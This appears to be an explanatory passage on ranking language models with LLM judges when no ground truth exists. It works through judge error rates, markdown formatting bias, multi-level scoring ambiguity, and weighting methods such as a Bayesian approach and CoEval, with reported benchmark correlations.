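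With two levels, suppose a judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model with accuracy $a$ then has a pass rate of

$$0.7a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.3a$$

Models with accuracies of 80% and 60% pass 64% and 58% of the time, so even this poor judge ranks them correctly. The judge's error rates can be unknown, as long as they are the same for every model and the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

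Surface features can break the second condition. If the weaker model's use of markdown leads the judge to accept 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, its pass rate rises to 72% and it takes the lead. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether it leads because it is more accurate. Vossler and colleagues do allow for judges that favour their own answers, if there are at least two judges and four models.

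With three or more levels, even unlimited data may not settle the order. Suppose a score of 1 means wrong, 2 partly right and 3 fully right. The last two columns show each model's true average score under two assumptions about the judge:

| Model | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | If the judge is always right | If a third of fully right answers get a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 | 2.05 |
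| B | 40% | 25% | 35% | 1.95 | 2.13 |

The same judge scores put model A ahead if the judge is accurate and model B ahead if the judge is strict. Very large differences between models, or prior knowledge about the judge, can still determine the ranking.

Vossler and colleagues therefore propose a Bayesian method with explicit assumptions about the judges, which can be varied to see how the ranking changes. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini as judges on GPQA, the method's rank correlation with the true order was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a simple average. On MMLU-Pro, the recommended version scored 0.82, slightly below the simple average's 0.83, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement in rankings is too strong. The method's intervals were more reliable, but on Omni-MATH, under the basic assumptions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time.

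Other methods use the verdicts themselves to estimate how reliable each judge is. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* adds a term for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model, so that judges that distinguish clearly between better and worse models count for more. *CoEval* (2026) gives more weight to judges that agree with the panel and to questions that separate the models. This weighting raised the rank correlation with true accuracy from 0.88 to 0.95 for 13 models, and a judge that answered at random received no weight.

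A random judge is easy to detect because it agrees with the other judges only by chance. But if most of the panel prefers markdown, scoring by agreement may give less weight to a judge that doesn't share the preference. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. To catch a formatting bias, those examples would have to include plain correct answers and well-formatted wrong ones.
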